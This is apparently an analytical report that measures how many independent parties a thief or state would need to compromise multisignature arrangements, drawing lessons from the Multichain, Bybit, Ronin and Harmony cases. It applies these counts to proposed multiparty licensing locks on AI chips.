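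The sums are uncertain. The Singapore High Court put the first transfers at over $127 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* put the sister's transfers at around $107 million, while Crowdfund Insider suggested she might hold $220 million. The team did not know who had made the first transfers, so calling them a theft is an assumption.

One cloud account was apparently enough to authorise the withdrawals, whoever made them. Its holder could also have blocked withdrawals by switching off every machine. After Zhaojun's arrest, the team could not maintain the machines properly. It also could not take down the website, so it publicly asked GoDaddy, the company where the site's address was registered, to do it.

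### Bybit's false display

On 21 February 2025 Bybit's staff set out to move ether from a cold wallet, kept offline for safety, to one connected to the internet. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that several employees had to approve each transfer through Safe, an outside company's service.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers used a Safe developer's computer to alter Safe's website. The altered site showed Bybit's signers the transfer they expected but sent a different request to the devices that held their keys. Three signers approved the request, which replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers. The attackers then emptied the wallet.

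All three approvals were genuine, so nobody had to steal a key. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. In a broadcast two hours after the theft, summarised in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said all the signers had seen the same false display and that he had not checked the request on his own device.

Such a check might have helped, because the device was separate from the altered website. But the changed details appeared as long strings of code rather than a readable description. Bybit had also approved a legitimate request of a similar technical type in January, so even a careful signer might have let this one through.

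The three signers all relied on the same website, so their chances of noticing the switch were not independent. If each had independently had an even chance of noticing it, all three would have missed it one time in eight. Adding more signers who trusted the site would have added no protection.

On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that the attackers seemed to have compromised several signers' devices, which would have meant several separate failures. Five days later, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reported that the forensic firm Sygnia had instead traced the attack to malicious code in Safe's online storage. Someone had removed the code two minutes after the attack.

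Bybit (2025) then announced that two outside firms had found no sign of a breach in its own systems. Bybit had an interest in that conclusion, but Safe also acknowledged that the compromise was on its side. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that the attacker deleted the malware and command history from the developer's computer, so some details may never be known.

### What a list of names would have revealed

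The cases have four causes between them, and most involve more than one.

| Cause | Cases | Would a list of the keys' owners reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Harmony | Only if the list also gave k |
| Common ownership | Ronin, Harmony, Bybit | Yes |
| Permission never withdrawn | Ronin | No |
| Common account or tool | Multichain, Bybit | No |

Anyone who knew that one company stored all five keys to the Harmony bridge, and that two were enough to move funds, would have known almost everything that mattered about its security. A list of the five key addresses would have made the bridge look as if it had five keyholders.

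A list of Ronin's validators and their owners would have shown that Sky Mavis needed only one more signature, but not that the company could already produce it. To find that out, an analyst would have had to ask each keyholder who else could sign on its behalf and check the answer against the permissions in the software. Axie DAO might well have answered that nobody could, since the arrangement had ended three months earlier.

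An accurate list of the people operating Multichain's machines could still have been misleading, because the holder of the cloud account could take away their access. It would have been more useful to know who could lock each operator out.

Bybit's common ownership is less of a fault than the table suggests. The exchange wanted several signers so that a single dishonest or careless employee could not move its funds, not to share power with other organisations. The three approvals had to come from three people, which protected against a corrupt employee, but an attacker who controlled the website could get all three with one successful intrusion. Safe would not have appeared on any list of keyholders because it held no key.

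Unlike a hosting company, Safe also gave an attacker much more power to get transactions authorised than to block them. The wallet itself was a program on Ethereum that accepted properly signed requests from any sender, so if Safe's website had gone offline, Bybit's signers could probably have prepared their transfer with other software.

### What the operators changed

Sky Mavis began by raising the threshold from five of nine validators to eight. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company had chosen five because some validators fell behind the chain or got stuck. With a threshold of eight, two stuck validators were enough to stop withdrawals.

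If the four validators not run by Sky Mavis or Axie DAO each had a different owner, the change raised the number of owners needed to authorise a withdrawal from two to five. But it lowered the number needed to block a withdrawal from two to one, because Sky Mavis could do so alone with its four keys.

Sky Mavis also replaced its own validators and moved to separate infrastructure. By the time of the post-mortem, Ronin had 11 validators, and the company was aiming for 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. It blamed the theft on the small number of validators, but security also depends on who controls them. If 11 of 21 signatures were needed and one company ran ten validators and could sign for an eleventh, the same attack would still work.

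The choice of new validators therefore mattered more than their number. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* reports that Sky Mavis planned to divide the new validators among stakeholders, including partners and community members. Partners may have their own staff and machines but still depend on Sky Mavis for business or use software it supplies.

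Harmony raised its threshold from two to four, according to Rekt. An attacker then needed two more keys, but if Harmony still stored all five, the number of owners needed to authorise a transaction was still one. It is also unclear whether a threshold of four would have prevented the theft, because Harmony said only that the attacker had decrypted "a number of" keys.

Multichain closed without making any changes.

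Bybit moved most of its funds out of Safe on the day of the theft. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) lists nine security audits within a month, more than 50 new measures, specialised hardware for storing keys, and security experts who supervise each approval from start to finish. Bybit also adopted multi-party computation (MPC). Multichain had used MPC before its own theft, so the technique does not guarantee that keyholders are independent. Nor would MPC alone have helped Bybit's signers see what they were approving. Supervision is more relevant to that problem, provided that the supervisors do not rely on the same screen as the signers.

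Safe hired the security firm Mandiant, according to Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack*, and now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match the details. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that this check works. They also note that someone who controlled the website could have changed whatever it displayed, so the check blocks one kind of attack but users still depend on the website.

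Some of the most useful changes limit what a set of approvals can do. After an attacker emptied the Ronin bridge in two transactions, Sky Mavis redesigned it to require human review of withdrawals that large. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet should have allowed only simple transfers, so that three approvals could not have replaced its program. They also suggest an internal service that checks every request against fixed rules. None of these measures has to change the number of keyholders, so two systems with the same authorising number can expose very different amounts to an attacker who obtains that many approvals.

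### What failures alone can show

These cases prove that a system requiring five approvals can still be robbed through a single intrusion. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many comparable systems exist. Four failures would be a rate of 10% among 40 systems but 0.1% among 4,000.

The same gap makes it hard to rank the causes. In two of the four cases, a single company owned enough keys to authorise a transaction, and in a third, one company owned nearly enough. This would be strong evidence that common ownership makes theft more likely if such ownership were rare among systems that had not been robbed, but the pattern would be expected by chance if most bridges and exchanges were set up this way.

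The analysis firm TRM Labs counted about 207 attacks in the first half of 2026, with losses of about $972 million, according to diffuser. The count covers reported attacks across the whole industry, so it is not a failure rate for k-of-n arrangements. The average loss was about $4.7 million, but Bybit alone lost more than all 207 victims combined, so the cases that investigators describe in most detail are far from typical.

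The cases may not be independent either. US authorities attributed the Ronin, Harmony and Bybit thefts to North Korean hackers, in Harmony's case according to The Record's *FBI*. The group is usually called Lazarus, though diffuser cautions that the name covers several overlapping operations. Even so, three of the four cases may reflect how one state's hackers choose and approach their targets more than the weaknesses that other thieves, insiders or governments would exploit.

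Reports of theft are also more likely to cover cases where funds were moved without proper authorisation than cases where funds could not be moved at all. A company that loses too many keys to move its own funds has no thief to pursue and may prefer to keep quiet, and the coins stay where they are. Of these four cases, only Multichain's gives much information about what happens when keyholders lose access.

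Thefts that a keyholder prevents by noticing something wrong and refusing to sign are the hardest to count, because the transaction never reaches the blockchain. Some records may exist elsewhere, since Rivas and colleagues say that signatures sent to Safe's service are considered public. A researcher could search there for requests that never gathered enough approvals, but could not tell from them whether someone had refused, forgotten to sign or changed their plans.

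## Scoring the keyholders of AI compute

Some researchers want AI chips to run large jobs only when several parties approve, much as Ronin's bridge released coins only after five validators had signed. Nobody has built such a system, so analysts have no shares to measure or failures to study. But the proposals are detailed enough for them to work out how many parties an attacker would need to control.

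### Proposals for sharing control of AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a "start switch" for risky training runs. A third party could hold the switch, or several parties could share control of it through digital votes and vetoes. Within one country, those parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper compares this with permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorised person takes part.

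The same paper warns that vetoes can concentrate power. They make it harder for one actor to take a step that affects everyone, but they also give each holder enormous power. Well-meant vetoes have stopped useful projects elsewhere, including some that would have served the vetoes' original purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving every party a veto over training runs on chips made under an agreement among chip-producing states. The chips would start working only once all parties had approved the run.

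*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how the lock could work. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple operation that the chip cannot do without. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, which returns a licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which then falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

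A thief with a stolen chip would have to defeat most of these blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. But someone who stole the authoriser's signing key could unlock every chip that trusts it. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys. The paper doesn't specify who the parties should be.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a second processor to each AI chip, sealed in a tamper-proof case, to check the chip's work against agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that this processor could require a time-limited licence for very large training runs. The licence might need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them.

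Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider who would set the rules. In their basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months. The chips then lock down unless the approvers have signed a new version or extended the old one. An extension needs fewer signatures, so that no single approver can hold the others hostage. With three approvers, the two counts depend on the act and the rule:

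| Act | Signatures needed | Authorising number | Blocking number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Extend the old rules | 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Extend the old rules | 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones in force in its own data centres. If an extension takes two signatures, any two approvers can threaten to let everyone's chips lock down unless the third meets their demands.

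Aarne and Petrie also discuss k-of-n votes among a larger group of states. A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block new rules alone, not n − k as they write. If a change needs five votes out of seven, a state with two votes can't block it, because the other five are enough to pass it. A state that negotiated for n − k votes to secure a veto would be one vote short.

By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that one central authority, such as a national regulator or treaty body, issue the licences. Both numbers are then 1, unless the authority splits its signing key among separate parties.

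### What exists so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative. Such control has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what a chip should do when a signatory does not respond. Off-switches and FlexHEG processors rank one step higher, as mechanisms that need research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

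The H100, which is already on the market, has some of the parts. Its manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, before starting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update might be enough to add operating licences to current chips. This would be much quicker than designing new chips, but it would give whoever signs the firmware a great deal of power.

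*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) explains that approval by several parties is already standard for digital assets. Researchers have also written software that counts approvals for AI systems. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) applies k-of-n signing to decisions about halting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Its tests used three imaginary signatories and included a forged signature and an attempt to count one of them twice. The paper reports no false acceptances across 1,000 events in simulated attempts at capture. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) describes a similar check for robot software, which might need approval from the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator.

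According to both papers, an attacker must compromise at least k different signatories. The tests support this only if the signatories are independent. A program can reject Alice's second signature because it carries the same key as her first, but it cannot check whether Alice and Bob work for the same company.

### What carries over from blockchains

Three searches of a preprint archive and one web search found no published Nakamoto coefficient or effective number for the keyholders of AI compute, though a search this small could have missed one. The method below is therefore an untested adaptation of the blockchain measures to AI governance.

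The closest related work is *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a mathematical model in which people affected by an AI agent contribute money for or against letting it run. The model measures each side's support by adding up the square roots of its contributions and squaring the sum. This equals the side's total contribution multiplied by Hill's effective number of order ½. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each, so their total is 20, their effective number is 5 and their support is 100. One objector gives 36 and has a support of 36, so the agent may run.

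That effective number describes the contributors, not the keyholders. A thousand people could vote while one official holds the signing key. The decision takes effect only when someone uses that key to sign a licence for the chips, and Chandra and colleagues stress that whoever holds it is the real authority.

A count that uses the threshold is the natural way to score the keys themselves. Liu and colleagues prefer the Nakamoto coefficient to an index of dispersion for token votes because a proposal either reaches the required number or does not, and the same is true of a chip that checks for k signatures. But if seven keyholders have one key each and are all independent, the coefficient for a 5-of-7 rule is 5, which is already clear from the rule, so the useful information is in how the keyholders depend on one another.

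Finding these dependencies should be easier than finding out who is behind a mining pool. Miners can stay anonymous and easily create extra names, but the body that appoints keyholders can refuse any candidate who won't disclose its owners, funders and suppliers, and can send auditors to check the answers. Each keyholder also has exactly one key, so nobody has to estimate shares from a sample of blocks.

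Averages are less useful when there are few keyholders, because moving one key can change an effective number a lot and very different arrangements can have the same value. Suppose four of seven keyholders are in one country and the other three are each in a different country. The effective number of countries by HHI is 49/19, or 2.6. It is also 2.6 if two countries have three keyholders each and a third has one. If an action needs four approvals, a country can authorise it alone only in the first case. A list of keys per country is as short as the effective number and much more informative.

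### Seven keyholders and five approvals

Suppose an international body appoints seven keyholders, and a large training run needs approval from any five of them. Four keyholders are in country A, two in country B and one in country C. Five keep their keys in devices from supplier X, and two use devices from supplier Y.

| Counted by | Keys in each group | Authorising number | Blocking number | Effective number (1/HHI) |
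|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 each | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Country | 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Supplier | 5, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |

Country A has only four keys, so its government would need help from B or C to authorise a run. It could block any run alone, because the other countries have three keys between them. Supplier X could do both if a flaw or hidden access in its devices let someone use the keys or disable them. The effective numbers are lower for countries and suppliers than for names, which correctly indicates that control is more concentrated. But the 2.3 for countries doesn't show that authorising a run takes two countries while blocking it takes one.

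Changing the number of approvals moves the problem around:

| Approvals needed | Authorising number by name, country, supplier | Blocking number by name, country, supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 5, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 6, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 7, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

Lowering the threshold to four lets country A authorise runs alone. Raising it to six stops supplier X from doing so, but it also lets country B and supplier Y, with two keys each, block every run.

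No threshold can solve this. A group with m keys cannot authorise alone if m is at most k − 1, and cannot block alone if m is at most n − k. Adding these limits shows that both hold only if 2m is at most n − 1. Any group with at least half of the keys, such as Country A with four of the seven, can therefore authorise or block alone whatever the threshold. If there are only two suppliers, one of them must serve at least half of the keyholders, so protection against both misuse and deadlock requires at least three suppliers.

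The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose each keyholder belongs to exactly one of *D* groups and authorising takes at least *a* groups. Any *a* − 1 groups have fewer than *k* keys, so the remaining *D* − *a* + 1 groups have enough to block. The authorising and blocking numbers therefore add up to at most *D* + 1. With three countries, the best balanced result is two for each. Getting three for each requires keyholders from at least five countries.

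The appointing body could improve the system in the example by moving one seat from country A to country C, adding a third supplier so that none serves more than three keyholders, and lowering the threshold to four. The keyholders would then be split 3, 2 and 2 by country and also by supplier, and both numbers would be two whichever grouping is used. The authorising number by name would fall from five to four, so an assessor who counted only names would think the system had become easier to misuse.

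If only two suppliers exist, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could instead each make a processor to the same specification, and a device containing both would lock unless they agreed. If every keyholder had such a device, neither supplier could authorise anything alone, though either could still block everything. The device would also need a tamper-proof case that both blocs trusted.

### How to score a proposed set of keyholders

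An assessor could proceed as follows:

1. State the act and the threat. Starting a run, renewing a licence, changing the rules and replacing a keyholder may each need a different number of signatures, and a thief can reach different keyholders than a government can.
2. List what each keyholder depends on: the government whose laws apply, the body that appoints or dismisses it, its funders, its hosting company, and the makers of its hardware and software.
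3. Decide whether each dependency could produce the keyholder's signature or only prevent it.
4. Add every way to carry out the act without the keyholders.
5. Find the smallest group that could authorise the act and the smallest that could block it.
6. Report both numbers as ranges, and name the groups that produce them.

The list in step 2 should also include the source of each keyholder's information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that keyholders need to understand a training run before they can judge it, but that some details may be too sensitive to share. The keyholders might therefore all rely on one summary from the developer, or on one auditor's report. A false summary could then mislead them all, as the altered website misled Bybit's signers. The paper suggests research into zero-knowledge proofs, which could prove certain facts about a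 run without disclosing the rest.

Step 3 can change the result more than any other. A government may find it much easier to forbid a signature than to force one, especially if the keyholder's staff can leave the country. In the 5-of-7 example, the authorising number is 1 if supplier X can use the keys in its devices. If the supplier cannot use them, the number is 2 if governments can force keyholders to sign and 5 if they cannot. The assessor should report a range of 1 to 5 until an audit of the devices and the laws narrows it. The blocking number ranges from 1 to 3.

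Step 5 has to cover all kinds of dependency together. Suppose three of seven keyholders are in one country and each of the other four is in a country of its own. If a run needs five approvals, authorising it takes three countries. Suppose also that the largest suppliers serve two keyholders each, so authorising the run also takes three suppliers. If one of these suppliers serves two keyholders outside the country with three, that country and that supplier together control five keys. The authorising number is then two, although counting by country or by supplier alone gives three.

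The assessor must also count the signatures that the chip checks. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a proposal for controlling digital payments, separates the officers who must approve a transfer from the machines that sign it, because the officers may hold no part of the key and the machines' operators may have no authority to approve anything. If a treaty council requires ten of 15 states to vote for a licence, but any two of three machines at its secretariat can sign one, an intruder who controls two of those machines could issue a licence without any votes.

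### Ways around the keyholders

Firmware is the most obvious way around the keyholders. If a chip checks licences in firmware, the company that signs its updates can release a version that skips the check. The authorising number is then one, even if 20 keyholders must approve every licence. Aarne and Petrie's design avoids this by requiring the approvers to sign firmware updates. Petrie's security blocks do the checking in fixed circuits, which an update cannot change, but someone could add a back door during design or manufacture. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

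*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a regulator could renew chip licences while the chip's producer administers them. If the producer's servers hold the signing key, the producer counts as a keyholder whatever its contract says. So do the custodians of any backup copies. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, because chips would stop working permanently if someone destroyed every key, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

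A chip might check five separate signatures or one joint signature that five keyholders produce together. The robot software paper chose separate signatures partly because joint signing would tie all the signers into one system, which could become a shared dependency. Separate signatures may also offer more protection against a quantum computer. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* considers a machine that needs 12 to 23 minutes to break a key. If the chips' keys were equally vulnerable, that machine would need one to two hours to break five separate keys but at most 23 minutes to break a joint one. Petrie would wire the public keys into the chip, so their owners could not replace them after such an attack, and recommends quantum-resistant methods for some of the security blocks.

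Some chips will have no lock. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer graphics chips to break an agreement. A high authorising number limits only the chips that check for signatures, so the assessor should also report those chips' share of the relevant computing power.

### Undiscovered ties

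One objection is that the score relies on a list of dependencies that will never be complete. Ronin's forgotten permission would not have appeared on an ordinary list of owners and suppliers. The technical literature on AI chips doesn't supply all the missing entries either. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, states that it does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which would create many of the ties between keyholders.

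But each overlooked link between keyholders changes the number of parties needed to authorise or block an act by at most one, just as it does the Nakamoto coefficient. If an assessor has missed at most two links, a system that appears to need five parties to authorise an act needs at least three, and one that appears to need three to block it may need only one. A supplier shared by five keyholders counts as four links, which can reduce the number needed to authorise an act from five to one.

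An assessor can therefore report how many undiscovered links it would take to make the system fail. This is more honest than claiming to have found them all, and it helps the assessor decide where to keep looking. In the improved 4-of-7 arrangement, one link between two countries' keyholders, such as a treaty binding those countries to act together, would let a single group both authorise and block.

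### Keyholders who are easier to corrupt

Counting keyholders gives a poorly funded office the same weight as a well-defended agency. This is simple to correct when the keys are equal and independent. The easiest way to authorise an act is then to corrupt the k weakest keyholders, and the easiest way to block it is to corrupt the n − k + 1 weakest.

Suppose seven keyholders would cost 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 8 units to corrupt. An attacker would then need 12 units to authorise an act that requires five approvals, and 4 units to block it. Doubling the security of the two strongest keyholders would change neither figure, but spending the same money on the three weakest would raise both. Nobody can measure these costs precisely, but auditors may be able to agree on which keyholders are weakest, which is enough to show where improvements would help.

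Shared dependencies complicate this calculation, because the price of corrupting a supplier may depend little on how many keyholders it serves. If supplier X in the earlier example cost 6 units to compromise, an attacker could get five keys through it for half the price of corrupting five keyholders separately.

### Appointments made to suit the score

Once the score affects who is appointed, candidates and their sponsors have a reason to manipulate it. A government that wants five keys can finance organisations in five countries to hold them. Aarne and Petrie note that a state might divide its votes among independent representatives, but would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. If one state can dismiss several representatives, an assessor should therefore count them as one group, even if they promise to act independently.

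Keyholders depend on the body that appoints them, much as Lido's operators depend on the LDO holders who can replace them. If that body can replace five of seven keyholders by a simple vote, the authorising number might be five for an attack that must succeed today, but one, the appointing body itself, for an attack that can wait a year. Ansari lists how signatories are selected as an open question for multiparty control, so a published proposal may not contain enough information to calculate the number for the slower attack.

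A group of keyholders could also score highly because of its variety rather than its competence. For example, all seven keyholders might use one excellent supplier, with a 1% chance each year of a flaw that affects every device. Alternatively, each might use a different, less reliable supplier whose failures are independent of the others'.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least 5 devices fail | Chance that at least 3 devices fail |
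|---|---|---|
| One supplier with a 1% chance of failure | 1% | 1% |
| Seven suppliers with a 5% chance each | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| Seven suppliers with a 10% chance each | 0.02% | 2.6% |

If a failure exposes the keys, five failures let an attacker authorise a run. If a failure only disables the devices, three can block a run. Using seven suppliers, each five times less reliable than a single excellent one, still makes both outcomes less likely. If they are ten times less reliable, misuse remains much less likely but deadlock becomes more likely. The authorising and blocking numbers are the same in both cases, so a score cannot replace a judgement about the suppliers' quality.

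### Preventing misuse or avoiding deadlock

A single score would have to weight each number, and the right weights depend on what happens when the keyholders fail to agree. Under the off-switch proposals, chips stop when their licences run out. If Petrie's licences lasted for days, then under a 5-of-7 rule any three keyholders could shut down all the covered chips within days. That power is useful in an emergency but dangerous if the chips run hospitals or power grids. Longer licences leave more time to settle a dispute but delay an emergency stop.

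Some people would regard easy blocking as an advantage. Aarne and Petrie mention the view that AI development should need the consent of every major party because it affects all of humanity. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would give every participating nation significant capabilities as part of a deterrence regime. If those capabilities let any one nation stop a project, the blocking number would be one, and some of the nations able to block might hold no key. The objection in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* applies fully here, because a nation could use its veto to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

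Designers can reduce the conflict by setting different approval thresholds for different acts. A new training run might require approval from five of the seven keyholders, while renewing licences for services already in use might require only three. Renewal would then have a blocking number of five. The chips would have to distinguish training from running existing services, or someone could train a new model under a renewal licence.

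Aarne and Petrie propose a fallback called a baseline ruleset, which would keep small-scale computing available after the main rules expired, so that a deadlock would stop frontier research but not everything else. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.

The blocking number also does not show who would gain from a deadlock. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, disabling everyone else's chips while its own kept running.
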